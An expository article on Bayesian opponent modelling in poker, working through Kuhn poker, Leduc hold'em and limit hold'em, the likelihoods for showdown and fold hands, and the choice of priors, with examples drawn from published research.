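# Bayesian opponent modelling in poker

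## Poker as a game of hidden cards and unknown strategies

Bayesian opponent modelling is a method of playing poker against a particular opponent whose habits are unknown at the start. The player begins with a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might be using, revises it by Bayes' rule as play continues, and chooses actions that do well against the current estimate of the opponent. Most research on it concerns two-player poker, which is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses.

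Game theory provides a way to play such a game without knowing anything about the opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy earns on average at least a fixed amount, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. One seat may be worse than the other, but if the players swap seats after every hand, the disadvantage evens out and nobody can beat an equilibrium player in the long run.

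This kind of safety can mean giving up substantial winnings, though. *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game* (Hoehn, 2006) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability 1/3. Against someone who always plays rock, this strategy breaks even on average, while a player who noticed the habit could win every round by playing paper. Poker is less extreme because an equilibrium strategy wins something from gross blunders, but it still misses most of what a well-informed player would win from a weak opponent.

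### Three games

Full-scale poker is too large for working out such things by hand, so researchers also use two miniatures. In 1950 Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut the game down to three cards, which later writers call the jack, the queen and the king, from lowest to highest. Both players put one unit (the ante) into the pot and draw one card each, and nobody sees the third card. The first player then bets one more unit or passes, and the hand takes one of five courses:

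| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | fold | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

A player calls by matching the other player's bet and folds by giving up the pot. If neither player folds, the hand ends in a showdown, where both turn over their cards.

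*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012), a paper first presented in 2005, introduced Leduc hold'em, a somewhat richer game. The deck has six cards, in two suits of three ranks. Each player antes 1 unit and receives one private card, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up a shared card, called the board card, and there is a second round of betting. A player can fold, call, or raise, which means matching the other player's total and adding a fixed amount. Raises are 2 units in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets a round. At a showdown, the better combination of private card and board card wins, and a pair beats any unpaired hand.

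Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a poker game for two players ("heads-up") in which the rules fix the size of every bet ("limit"). Each player receives two private cards from an ordinary 52-card deck. Three board cards follow (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting before the flop and after each of these deals. In the version Southey and colleagues use, raises are 10 units in the first two rounds and 20 in the last two, with at most four bets a round. Play opens with forced bets of 5 and 10 units, the small and big blinds. The player who makes the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five board cards wins the pot. The game has on the order of 10^18 states. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that a computer examining three billion states a second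 would need ten years to visit each one once.

### Strategies and equilibrium in Kuhn poker

A poker player must act without seeing the opponent's cards. Everything the player does know at a decision, including their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far, makes up an information set. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the queen, has passed, and now faces a bet. The opponent could hold either the jack or the king. These two states of the game belong to the same information set, so the first player must use the same strategy in both. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, counting both players', and Leduc hold'em has 288. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10^14, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

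A behaviour strategy is a rule giving a probability to each action at every information set. In Kuhn poker common sense settles most of these probabilities. Nobody should call a bet with the jack, which always loses, or fold the king, which always wins. Betting the queen is pointless too. The first player does at least as well by passing and perhaps calling later, and a second player who bets it after a pass can expect a call only from the king. Five probabilities remain open:

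- α, that the first player bets the jack, which is a bluff;
- β, that the first player, having passed with the queen, calls a bet;
- γ, that the first player bets the king;
- η, that the second player calls a bet with the queen;
- ξ, that the second player bets the jack after a pass, which is also a bluff.

Hoehn gives the first player's average winnings per hand in terms of these five. With the terms regrouped, the formula is

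u = (1/6) × [ α(1 − 3η) + β(3ξ − 1) + γ(η − ξ) − ξ ].

The factor 1/6 comes from the six equally likely deals. The β term illustrates how the other terms are derived. Calling with the queen turns a loss of 1 into a win of 2, a gain of 3, if the opponent is bluffing with the jack, and into a loss of 2 if the opponent has the king. The opponent is equally likely to hold either card, but always bets with the king and bets with the jack only with probability ξ, so the call is worth 3ξ − 1.

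A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one given opponent strategy. Because u is linear in α, β and γ, the best response here sets each of them to 1 if the bracket beside it is positive and to 0 if the bracket is negative. A player who knows the opponent's strategy therefore does not need to randomise, except to avoid becoming predictable.

The same formula gives the equilibrium. If the second player sets both η and ξ to 1/3, all three brackets are zero, and the result is −1/18 whatever the first player does. The first player can likewise make η and ξ irrelevant by setting 3α = γ and 3β = 1 + γ. This gives a family of equilibrium strategies, (α, β, γ) = (γ/3, (1 + γ)/3, γ), one for every γ between 0 and 1, and each also yields −1/18. Kuhn proved that there are no other equilibria. The game is thus worth −1/18 of an ante per hand to the first player, a disadvantage that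 Kuhn thought was plausibly due to having to take the initiative.

Bluffing is part of this solution, even though the solution assumes nothing about psychology. The second player must bet the jack, the worst card in the deck, one time in three. If the second player never bet the jack, a bet would always mean the king, and the first player could safely fold every queen. The first player bets one jack for every three kings, which makes calling and folding equally good for an opponent with the queen. (At γ = 0 the first player never bets in the opening round, and so never bluffs.) The right amount of bluffing depends on the stakes. Kuhn also solved the game for other ratios of bet to ante, and when the bet is twice the ante, neither player bluffs under correct play and the game becomes even.

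### What a wrong bluffing rate gives away

In the next example, the second player calls with the queen at the correct rate, one time in three, but bluffs at the wrong rate. The table uses the payoff formula to show the winnings, in antes per hand, for three first-player strategies.

| First player's strategy | Opponent never bluffs | Opponent bluffs 1/3 of the time | Opponent always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
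| Any equilibrium strategy | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |
| Fold the queen to a bet, always bet the king | +1/18 | −1/18 | −5/18 |
| Call with the queen, never open with the king | −1/6 | −1/18 | +1/6 |

Against an opponent who never bluffs, the best response is to believe every bet. Against one who always bluffs, it is to call with the queen and to hold back with the king, so that the jack has a chance to bet into it. Either way the losing seat becomes a winning one. Exploitability is the name for how much more than the game value a best-responding opponent can win from a strategy: it is 1/9 for the opponent who never bluffs and 2/9 for the one who always does. (In games where players alternate seats, Johanson and colleagues average the figure over both.)

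The equilibrium player gets none of this. The top row is flat, and would be for every combination of η and ξ, because the equilibrium conditions removed both from the formula. Equilibrium play profits only from cruder errors, and not always from those. Suppose the second player calls bets with the jack but otherwise bluffs and calls correctly. The equilibrium strategies with γ = 1 and γ = 0 have the same guarantee, but only the first profits from this mistake. With γ = 1, the first player always bets the king, wins an extra unit when the king faces a jack, and averages +1/9 per hand. With γ = 0, the first player never opens with a bet, so the mistake never occurs and the result is still −1/18.

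The table also shows the risk in trying to exploit an opponent. The two exploiting strategies are opposites, and the wrong one loses three to five times as much as the equilibrium. Which one is right depends on whether the opponent bluffs more or less than 1/3 of the time. The closer the bluffing rate is to 1/3, the less a player gains by discovering it. A second player who plays the queen correctly and bluffs anywhere between 1/6 and 1/2 of the time still wins on average from that seat, even against a best response.

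Bowling and colleagues have essentially solved limit hold'em. Their program Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so little that even a perfect adversary could not reliably demonstrate an advantage over it in a lifetime of play. How to exploit a particular opponent remains an open problem. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) shows that established methods can fail to learn even a fixed opponent's strategy in a small two-player game, however long play continues.

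Bowling and colleagues ran Cepheus against older programs whose exploitability they could compute, which shows how much it forgoes. Hyperborean 2009, a competition entry from the University of Alberta, would lose 440.8 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a best response, but it lost 18.9 to Cepheus. Against seven Alberta programs from 2007 to 2011, Cepheus won between 4 and 10 per cent of what a best response would have won. A best response requires perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy, so no learner would win all of the remainder, but a learner could still gain much more than Cepheus did, even against these programs, which were not weak for their time.

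The safe strategy looks better against people. Visitors to a public website played Cepheus, and even the top fifth of those who played at least 500 games lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A professional hopes to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player. Nobody knows how much more a best response would have won from these visitors. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) reports results against deliberately weak opponents, measured in small bets, the size of a raise in the early rounds. A near-equilibrium program won 0.646 small bets per hand from an opponent that always folded, and modelling raised that only to about 0.72. The same program won 0.854 from an opponent that acted at random, while three versions of a program that modelled its opponent won between 1.77 and 2.29, even though they played the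 equilibrium for the first third of each match. The gain from modelling therefore depends heavily on the kind of mistake the opponent makes.

### Luck, short matches and folded cards

To collect that gain, a player must find out how the opponent plays. Trying different strategies and comparing the winnings is close to hopeless, because the standard deviation of a single hand of limit hold'em is around 5 big blinds. Bowling and colleagues calculate that after 100,000 ordinary hands, the 95 per cent margin of error on a player's winning rate is still 31 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is more than Cepheus won per hand from any of those seven programs. After 200 hands, the same calculation gives a margin of nearly 700 thousandths, which exceeds even the 440.8 thousandths that a perfect exploiter could win per hand from Hyperborean 2009. A modeller therefore has to learn from the actions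 and cards, which contain far more information than the winnings.

Two hundred hands is also a realistic allowance. Southey and colleagues assume no more than two or three hundred against a human, and Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, think there may be only 50 or 100. Data from the Cepheus website support the lower figure, since only 7,878 of 39,564 usernames finished even one match of 100 games. Limit hold'em has hundreds of trillions of information sets, so a player will almost never meet the same one twice in so few hands. Even in Kuhn poker, with two unknown probabilities to estimate, learning to exploit an opponent fully can take several hundred hands.

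Some hands also give only an incomplete observation of the opponent's play. When a hand ends in a fold, the opponent's card stays face down, so a first player who folds a queen to a bet never learns whether the opponent held the king or the jack.

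## Separating uncertainty about the cards from uncertainty about the opponent

When an opponent folds, the modeller knows neither which card they held nor what strategy led them to fold it. The card changes by chance with every deal, but the strategy carries over to the next hand, so it is worth learning. Each is hard to infer without the other. If the opponent folds only jacks, a fold means they held a jack, but if they fold nearly everything, they could have held almost any card. Knowing the folded cards would help the modeller work out which kind of player this is.

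### One folded hand in Kuhn poker

Suppose the modeller has the first seat in Kuhn poker, holds the king and bets. The opponent, who has the queen or the jack with equal probability, folds. Suppose also that the modeller knows this opponent's strategy, which is to fold the jack always and to call with the queen one time in three, the equilibrium rate. The probability of a fold is then

½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 5/6,

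and by Bayes' rule the folded card was the queen with probability (½ × 2/3) ÷ 5/6 = 0.4. That is not far from the 0.5 the modeller started with, because this opponent usually folds the queen too.

This calculation takes the strategy as given and infers only the card. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example that does the same from the other player's position. The first player always passes with the jack or the queen, and passes with the king two times in three. After a pass, an onlooker's probabilities for the jack, queen and king are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2/3, or 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. A second player who holds the queen also rules out that card, leaving 0.6 for the jack and 0.4 for the king.

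*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two players each have one of 52 cards, but only a referee can see them. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities announced for the player's real card. Everyone can then update their beliefs about both cards by Bayes' rule, and no private information remains. This game is strategically the same as the ordinary one, in which players see their own cards, provided that the players in the ordinary game know each other's strategies. Brown and colleagues assume this for their analysis, but point out that a real opponent doesn't announce these probabilities, so a program playing one does not know the true probabilities of the opponent's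 cards.

An opponent modeller doesn't get this announcement, so η, the probability that the opponent calls with the queen, is unknown. If we still assume that the jack always folds, the opponent folds with probability 1 − η/2 and calls with probability η/2. For a fixed observation, the corresponding probability is the likelihood, viewed as a function of η.

For a very simple prior, suppose the opponent is equally likely to be someone who never calls with the queen (η = 0) or someone who always does (η = 1). Together with the two possible cards, this makes four equally likely cases:

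| Type of opponent | Opponent's card | Response to the bet |
|---|---|---|
| never calls with the queen | queen | fold |
| never calls with the queen | jack | fold |
| always calls with the queen | queen | call |
| always calls with the queen | jack | fold |

A fold eliminates the third case and leaves the other three equally likely. The probability that the opponent is the type who never calls is now 2/3, and the probability that the folded card was the queen is 1/3. One calculation has updated the modeller's beliefs about both the strategy and the card. A call or a glimpse of a folded queen would have settled the type immediately. A fold with the card hidden is weaker evidence, but each further fold to a bet with the king doubles the odds in favour of the type who never calls. After ten folds in a row the odds are 1,024 to 1, even if the modeller never sees the opponent's cards.

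### The probability of a complete hand

Southey and colleagues give the general version of this calculation for limit hold'em games. They describe a hand, as an observer who could see every card would record it, by five components:

H = (C, D, R, A, B).

C and D are the private cards of the modeller and the opponent. A and B list their respective actions in order. R lists the board cards, and Rᵢ denotes any dealt before the players' ith decisions (often none). Hands vary in length, so dummy actions with probability 1 pad the short ones.

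Write σ for the modeller's behaviour strategy and τ for the opponent's. Let Yᵢ and Zᵢ be the public information, meaning the board cards and the betting so far, at the ith decision of the modeller and of the opponent. The probability of the hand is then

P(H | σ, τ) = P(C) × P(D | C) × ∏ P(Rᵢ | C, D, earlier board cards) × ∏ σ(Aᵢ | C, Yᵢ) × ∏ τ(Bᵢ | D, Zᵢ),

where ∏ means multiplying over all the decisions in the hand. This is the chain rule of probability combined with one fact about poker, which is that players can act only on what they know. The opponent's card D therefore never appears in the modeller's factors, and C never appears in the opponent's. Everything before σ depends on the deck alone.

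At a showdown the modeller knows all five components. To update, the modeller multiplies the prior probability of each candidate τ by the probability of the hand under that τ, then rescales so that the results add up to 1. Any factor that is the same for every candidate disappears in the rescaling. The deck factors are of this kind. In Leduc hold'em, for instance, they come to 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/120 for any showdown, whoever the opponent is. The modeller's own action probabilities also drop out, since they are known numbers that do not depend on τ. What remains is the showdown likelihood:

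P(showdown hand | τ) ∝ ∏ τ(Bᵢ | D, Zᵢ).

Once the opponent has shown their cards, the modeller multiplies together the probabilities that this opponent would have taken each of their actions with those cards.

In a fold hand D is missing, so the modeller adds up the probability of the hand over every holding D′ the opponent could have had, leaving out cards that are on the board or in the modeller's own hand. With a fair deck each possible D′ comes with the same deck factors, so these move outside the sum. The modeller's action probabilities move outside too, because the modeller chose those actions without seeing D′. This gives the fold likelihood:

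P(fold hand | τ) ∝ Σ_D′ ∏ τ(Bᵢ | D′, Zᵢ).

The same expression applies when the modeller folds. The fold cancels because it is the modeller's own action, but the opponent's earlier bets still count.

The order of the sum and the product matters, because one holding has to account for everything the opponent did in the hand. Consider a Leduc hand in which the modeller has a king, the opponent raises in the first round, the board card is a queen, and the opponent folds to a bet. (Call the three ranks jack, queen and king, as in Kuhn poker.) The opponent's card is one of the four that remain: a king, a queen or either of two jacks. Suppose that under some candidate strategy the opponent always makes the first-round raise with a king or queen and makes it one time in ten with a jack. After the board card, they fold a king with probability 0.2, a jack with probability 0.9 and the paired queen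 never. The sum of products is

1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38,

or 0.095 on average per card. A modeller who instead averaged each action over the four cards separately would get 0.55 for the raise and 0.5 for the fold, and their product, 0.275, is nearly three times too high. The mistake amounts to letting the opponent raise with one card and fold another.

In Texas hold'em, the sum over the opponent's possible holdings has 1,225 terms before the flop and 990 once all five board cards are out. A computer can easily evaluate it for one candidate strategy. The calculation becomes difficult when there are many candidates and many hands, because the posterior after a whole match is proportional to the prior times the product of the likelihoods of every hand played, and each likelihood is a sum of this kind.

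### What the model assumes

Southey and colleagues assume a fair deck, a stationary opponent and independence between the two players' strategies. They call the last two unrealistic.

If the deck dealt too many kings, inference from showdowns would be unaffected, because the deck factors would still be the same for every candidate τ. Fold hands do depend on fairness, because their likelihood weights the possible holdings equally. If the opponent in the Kuhn hand above received the queen two times in three instead of one in two, the probability that the folded card was a queen would be 4/7, not 0.4. A modeller who knows the true odds can put the weights back into the sum. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) keeps them in its general formula, as does Ganzfried's later work. The weights are also needed with a fair deck whenever the modeller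 groups holdings together. Before the board card in Leduc hold'em, if the modeller has a king, the opponent could hold the other king, either of two queens or either of two jacks, so the ranks have weights 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. An unknown bias in the deck would be harder to handle, because a run of folds could then mean either bad cards or a timid opponent, and only hands that revealed the cards could distinguish them.

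Stationarity allows the modeller to multiply likelihoods across hands, since each factor must refer to the same τ. Suppose an opponent folds every queen for a hundred hands and then calls with every queen for the next hundred. The posterior will be fairly concentrated around a calling rate of one half, although the opponent never played that way. Southey and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that modelling even stationary opponents in full-scale poker was still an open problem. They expect the framework to extend to changing opponents through priors that describe how strategies change.

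Independence needs a more careful reading. A modeller who is learning will keep adjusting σ to what the opponent has done, so the two strategies do become correlated in the course of a match. This does no harm. The modeller worked out the new σ from hands already in the posterior, so it contains no further information about τ, and the modeller's action probabilities cancel as before. Ganzfried, in proving that the posterior can converge on the opponent's true strategy, explicitly allows the modeller to choose each hand's strategy in the light of earlier observations. (The proof also requires that the modeller keep collecting informative observations. A player's own strategy cancels from the likelihood of a hand, but it still affects which hands come up.)

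It is a real problem if the modeller's strategy, σ, influences the opponent's strategy, τ. An opponent who adapts to the modeller's play also breaks stationarity. But stationarity does not seem to guarantee independence, although Southey and colleagues treat independence as a consequence of it. An opponent could study records of the modeller's past matches, prepare a counter-strategy and play it without change. That opponent is stationary, yet τ depends on σ. The likelihoods would still be correct, but the prior would be wrong because the modeller's own habits would be evidence about the opponent's strategy before the first deal.

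### What a player can know after the hand

Showdowns and folds are two cases of the more general question of how much a player can work out once a hand is over. Ganzfried expresses the answer as an observability function. For each player, the function maps each possible complete course of a hand, including the cards, to the set of courses that the player cannot tell apart from it.

Kuhn poker has 30 complete courses of play, six deals times five betting sequences. In 18 of them the hand ends in a showdown, and the set of courses consistent with what a player saw contains only the true one. The other 12 end with a fold, which leaves each player with a different set of two. For example, if the first player bets the king and the second folds the queen, the first player cannot rule out that the folded card was the jack, and the second cannot rule out that the bet was a bluff with the jack.

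The likelihood of any ending is then a sum over the members of the modeller's set, each weighted by the probability of its deal. This sum is the showdown formula when the set has one member and the fold formula when it has several.

The function covers every play the rules permit, even senseless ones. When the first player bets the jack and the second folds, Ganzfried's set includes a folded king, although the king is certain to win. Hoehn and colleagues assume the opponent never makes such blunders, so the folded card must be the queen. They note that some folds in Kuhn poker are therefore as informative as a showdown. Their assumption makes the king's term in the formula zero, though against a beginner it might be wiser to leave it small but positive.

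Other conventions about showing cards change the function but not the rest of the method. Ganzfried follows the practice of online poker, where both hands are normally visible at a showdown, but in live games a player can often discard a losing hand unseen. Even then the modeller knows that the hidden card lost, so a modeller who wins a showdown in Kuhn poker with the queen knows that the other card was the jack.

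Some earlier methods assume that all private information becomes visible after each hand, so the modeller can learn mostly by tallying the opponent's actions for each card. Ganzfried and Sun study the opposite extreme, where the modeller never sees the opponent's card. In their game, the modeller always has the queen, and the opponent holds a king or a jack and makes a big or a small bet. They also hide the modeller's winnings until the end, because winning or losing after a call would reveal the card. Tallies don't work in this game because the modeller can't tell whether a big bet should count towards the king or the jack. Real poker lies between these extremes, since some cards are shown and others are not.

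### The Bayesian Poker Program

A program can use Bayes' rule at every decision without having a distribution over strategies. One example is the Bayesian Poker Program, which Korb, Nicholson and Jitnah built for two-player five-card stud and described in *Bayesian Poker* (2013, first presented in 1999). In five-card stud, each player has one card face down and four face up, with a round of betting after each face-up card. The program had a separate Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by tables of conditional probabilities, for each betting round. It sorted hands into 17 types, from a low hand without a pair up to a straight flush. The network used the opponent's visible cards and latest action to compute probabilities for the opponent's current hand type, then for both players' final hands, and from these the program's chance of winning.

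All of this is inference about cards given a strategy. The program represented the opponent's strategy as four tables, one per round, which gave the probability of betting or raising, rather than passing or calling, with each type of hand. The tables began at even odds. The program then adjusted them for each opponent to match the observed relative frequencies, counting only hands that reached a showdown.

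The program beat both a rule-based program and one that considered only card odds, by margins far too large to be luck, and its results against human players did not differ significantly from breaking even. Learning seems to have contributed little to these results. Korb and colleagues compared its first 200 games against each opponent with its last 200 and found a significant improvement only against the card-odds program. They mainly blamed the crude opponent model, which, among other things, did not represent bluffing separately.

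They also acknowledged that counting only showdowns probably biased the tables, though they had not worked out how. In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the second player bluffs a third of the time with the jack, against a first player who always passes at the start, then calls a bet every time with the king and a third of the time with the queen. In nine hands with the jack, the second player passes six times on average, and all six end in a showdown. Of the three bluffs, the first player calls two on average. A record of showdowns would contain two bluffs in eight jacks, a rate of 25 per cent when the true rate is 33, because it omits the bluffs that worked. The fold likelihood avoids this bias by including those hands, with the jack as one of the cards the opponent could have held.

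Southey and colleagues single out a different limitation of the program, its use of one explicit strategy for the opponent with no measure of how uncertain that strategy was. This may not matter much for reading the current hand. In the Kuhn example with two types of opponent, the average calling rate with the queen was ½. After a fold, a modeller who assumed a rate of ½ would conclude that the card was the queen with probability 1/3, as would one who considered both types. For the next hand, however, the modeller who considered both types expects a calling rate of 1/3, whereas the one who was certain of ½ has no reason to change that estimate. A table entry of ½ could represent either modeller's belief, so the entry alone does not determine how much it should change after a fold.

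## Prior beliefs about how an opponent plays

The modeller who was undecided between an opponent who never calls with the queen and one who always does reached odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first after ten folds. Much of that certainty came from the prior. Suppose another modeller started by thinking that every calling rate η between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Both modellers initially expect the opponent to call with the queen half the time. After the same ten folds, the first modeller expects a call with the queen about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the second expects one 17 per cent of the time. The second estimate seems more sensible, since even an opponent who calls at the equilibrium rate has a (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent, chance of folding ten times in a row to a player betting the king.

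The prior is the modeller's beliefs about how the opponent plays before the first deal. Its influence usually fades over a long match, but 200 hands are too few for that. The prior determines how quickly the modeller's estimates change and how far evidence from one situation applies to another. In Kuhn poker, which has two unknown rates, speed matters most, but in Texas hold'em a modeller who can't apply evidence from one situation to another learns almost nothing.

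### A separate count for each information set

The usual choice for a set of action probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution. If the opponent has K possible actions with probabilities x₁, …, x_K, its density is

f(x₁, …, x_K) ∝ ∏ xᵢ^(αᵢ − 1),

where the parameters α₁, …, α_K are positive numbers. The expected probability of action i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters. With two actions this is a Beta distribution.

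For Leduc hold'em, Southey and colleagues place a Dirichlet distribution at each information set and make all of them independent. Each one is Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) over fold, call and raise. When a showdown reveals what the opponent did and with which card, the modeller adds 1 to the parameter for that action at that information set:

| What the modeller has seen there | Parameters (fold, call, raise) | Expected probabilities |
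|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| one raise | 2, 2, 3 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| seven raises and three calls | 2, 5, 9 | 0.13, 0.31, 0.56 |

The parameters therefore act like counts. Hoehn and colleagues treat each parameter as a number of pretend observations. Ganzfried and Sun subtract one first because Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) is flat, so they read Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) as having seen each action once. The arithmetic is the same either way. Larger parameters make the estimate slower to change. With a Dirichlet(20, 20, 20) prior, seeing one raise would move the expected probability of a raise only from 0.33 to 0.34. Hoehn and colleagues compared weak and strong priors in Kuhn poker and found that this slowness can hurt results in a short match.

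After a fold hand the modeller doesn't know which count to increase, and the posterior stops being a simple Dirichlet distribution.

A Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) prior describes competent players poorly, because it implies that the opponent will fold the best possible hand a third of the time on average. Ganzfried drew 100 opponents for Kuhn poker from a prior of this type, with both parameters equal to 2 at every decision. The best equilibrium strategy against each opponent won an average of 0.173 antes per hand, from a seat that loses 0.056 antes per hand against correct play.

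### Why this fails in Texas hold'em

Leduc hold'em is small enough for separate counts to be of some use. If the players alternate seats for 200 hands, the opponent will act first with a jack about 33 times, although many of those hands will end without a showdown. In Texas hold'em, only the information sets at the start of a hand are likely to recur in a short match. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, so a few will repeat within 200 deals. After the flop, there are about 26 million combinations of private cards and flop, even before counting the different betting sequences.

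With independent prior distributions, observations at one information set don't change the model's predictions at any other. Even if the opponent has raised at every opportunity for 200 hands, the model still assigns a raise a probability of one third at the next unfamiliar information set.

The independent prior also tightly constrains the opponent's overall style, even though it looks vague at each information set. For the opening decision before the flop, Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) gives the probability of raising with any particular two-card hand a standard deviation of 0.18, which allows almost any value. But the overall raising rate is an average over 1,326 independent draws, so its standard deviation is only about 0.005. The prior therefore assigns 95 per cent probability to the opponent opening with a raise on between 32.4 and 34.3 per cent of hands. This practically rules out both a cautious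 player who raises on a tenth of hands and an aggressive one who raises on most of them, the types a modeller would most like to tell apart.

A prior for hold'em has to treat an opponent's decisions as correlated, so that seeing the opponent raise with a weak hand in one situation increases the estimated chance of the same play in others.

### Ten parameters for a complete strategy

Southey and colleagues get this correlation from a prior designed by a poker expert. It describes a player by five numbers:

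| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r₀ | the fraction of the other player's possible hands that a hand must beat before this player opens the betting |
| r₁ | the same threshold for raising after someone has already bet |
| b | how often the player bluffs, as a fraction of the equilibrium rate |
| f | how often the player folds, as a fraction of the equilibrium rate |
| t | how often the player slow-plays, that is, holds back with a strong hand to set a trap |

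The model has ten parameters, five for how the opponent plays and five for how the opponent thinks the modeller plays. The second five presumably matter because the thresholds r₀ and r₁ depend on which hands the other player could hold, which depends on how that player bets. The expert chose a mean and a variance for each parameter, and the prior treats the ten as independent Gaussian variables. A fixed procedure turns any ten values into a complete behaviour strategy. Southey and colleagues omit its details because they wanted the prior only to demonstrate their method on a large game, where it gave at most a small advantage over an existing program that used no prior.

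The effect of a single observation is easy to work out for a simplified version. Suppose the modeller's belief about b has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other nine parameters are known. On the river, the opponent bets with a hopeless hand that an equilibrium player would bluff with 20 per cent of the time, and the showdown reveals it. The probability of this bluff is 0.2b, so the likelihood is proportional to b. For any prior with mean μ and variance s², multiplying by b and rescaling changes the mean to

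μ + s²/μ,

which here is 1 + 0.25/1 = 1.25. The modeller now expects 25 per cent more bluffing than before wherever the parameter b applies. A bluff on the turn that had an expected frequency of 8 per cent now has 10, although the opponent has never been in that situation during the match. Under the independent Dirichlet prior, the same showdown would have changed the estimate on the river with exactly those cards and that betting, and nothing else.

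A hand in which the opponent doesn't bluff also changes the estimate. If the opponent had instead shown down the hopeless hand without betting, the mean of b would have fallen from 1 to about 0.94. That change is a quarter the size of the change after a bluff, because not bluffing was four times as likely.

The accuracy of these inferences depends on the expert's assumption that a single number, b, governs bluffing in every situation. Some players bluff often on the river but hardly ever before it. No value of b describes such a player, and each bluff on the river makes the model's predictions for the earlier rounds worse.

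### An equilibrium as the starting point

Southey and colleagues suggest basing better priors on approximate equilibrium strategies or records of human play, and later researchers have tried both. An equilibrium is a convenient first guess because it requires no data about people and is sensible at every information set.

Ganzfried and Sandholm give the equilibrium strategy the same weight as five observed hands at each point in the public betting. If the equilibrium strategy is to raise half the time and the opponent has raised on three of ten occasions, the estimate is (5 × 0.5 + 3)/(5 + 10), or 37 per cent. They count actions regardless of the opponent's cards, so each observation affects the estimate for every hand the opponent might hold at that point.

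The model still assumes equilibrium play wherever the modeller has no observations, and this assumption is sometimes a poor one. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a hand against a program that raised at every opportunity. Their program had a very weak hand on the river and few observations of how this opponent responded to a series of raises there. It therefore relied on the prior, in which weak hands fold, and lost a significant amount by raising an opponent that never folded.

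Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, compared an equilibrium prior with one centred on random play. Their program played three-player Kuhn poker with a four-card deck against ten programs written by students and three exact equilibrium strategies. For each opponent in each seat, it drew ten candidate strategies from Dirichlet distributions centred on an equilibrium, then reweighted the candidates by Bayes' rule. It came first of the 14, winning 48 thousandths of a chip per hand, against 37 for the best equilibrium strategy. With the random-play prior, which set every Dirichlet parameter to 2, it lost 54 thousandths per hand and finished second to last.

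The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the equilibrium prior. One of the three equilibrium opponents played the same strategy on which that prior was centred. The program also drew only ten candidates, and ten draws from a prior centred on random play are unlikely to include a competent player. Its results improved when it drew more candidates from the equilibrium prior. Still, a gap of about 100 thousandths is large in a game where the equilibrium strategies win 30 to 47 thousandths, and most of the students' programs were presumably written to play well, as an equilibrium prior assumes.

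Equilibrium strategies never include certain actions, such as calling with the jack in ordinary Kuhn poker. A Dirichlet prior centred on the equilibrium would give these actions a probability of zero, and the estimate would stay at zero even after a weak player took them. Ganzfried and colleagues therefore raised every equilibrium probability below 0.05 to 0.05, and gave the prior a total weight of four observations. With an exact update, a single revealed call with the jack would raise the expected calling rate from 5 to 24 per cent.

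Ganzfried and Sun consider a prior that is uniform over a region around some reference strategy, which could be an equilibrium or the average strategy of a population. In rock-paper-scissors, the prior might be uniform over all strategies that play each move with a probability between 0.31 and 0.35. This describes a competent opponent with small flaws. However, their algorithm tracks only the corners of the region. Suppose a Kuhn player's bluffing rate is uniform between 0.2 and 0.4. One revealed bluff should raise the expected rate from 0.300 to 0.311, but an algorithm that uses only the two endpoints raises it to 0.333. Over a long match, its estimate will normally converge to one endpoint, even if the true rate is in between.

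### Priors from other people's hands

A modeller with records of many players can learn how people typically play and use that as a prior. Ponsen, Ramon and colleagues (2008), in *Bayes-Relational Learning of Opponent Models from Incomplete Information in No-Limit Poker*, did this with online no-limit cash games with up to nine players. They first learned a general model of how players act, which served as the prior, and then learned a correction for each player.

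To find the correction, they mixed examples of one player's actions with an equal number from the whole population and trained a decision tree to guess where each example came from. If w is the tree's probability that an action came from this player, then

probability for this player = probability for the population × w/(1 − w).

Suppose that players in general raise 20 per cent of the time in some situation, and that the tree gives a probability of 0.6 that a raise there came from this player. The ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the estimate of how often this player raises is 1.5 times the general rate, or 30 per cent.

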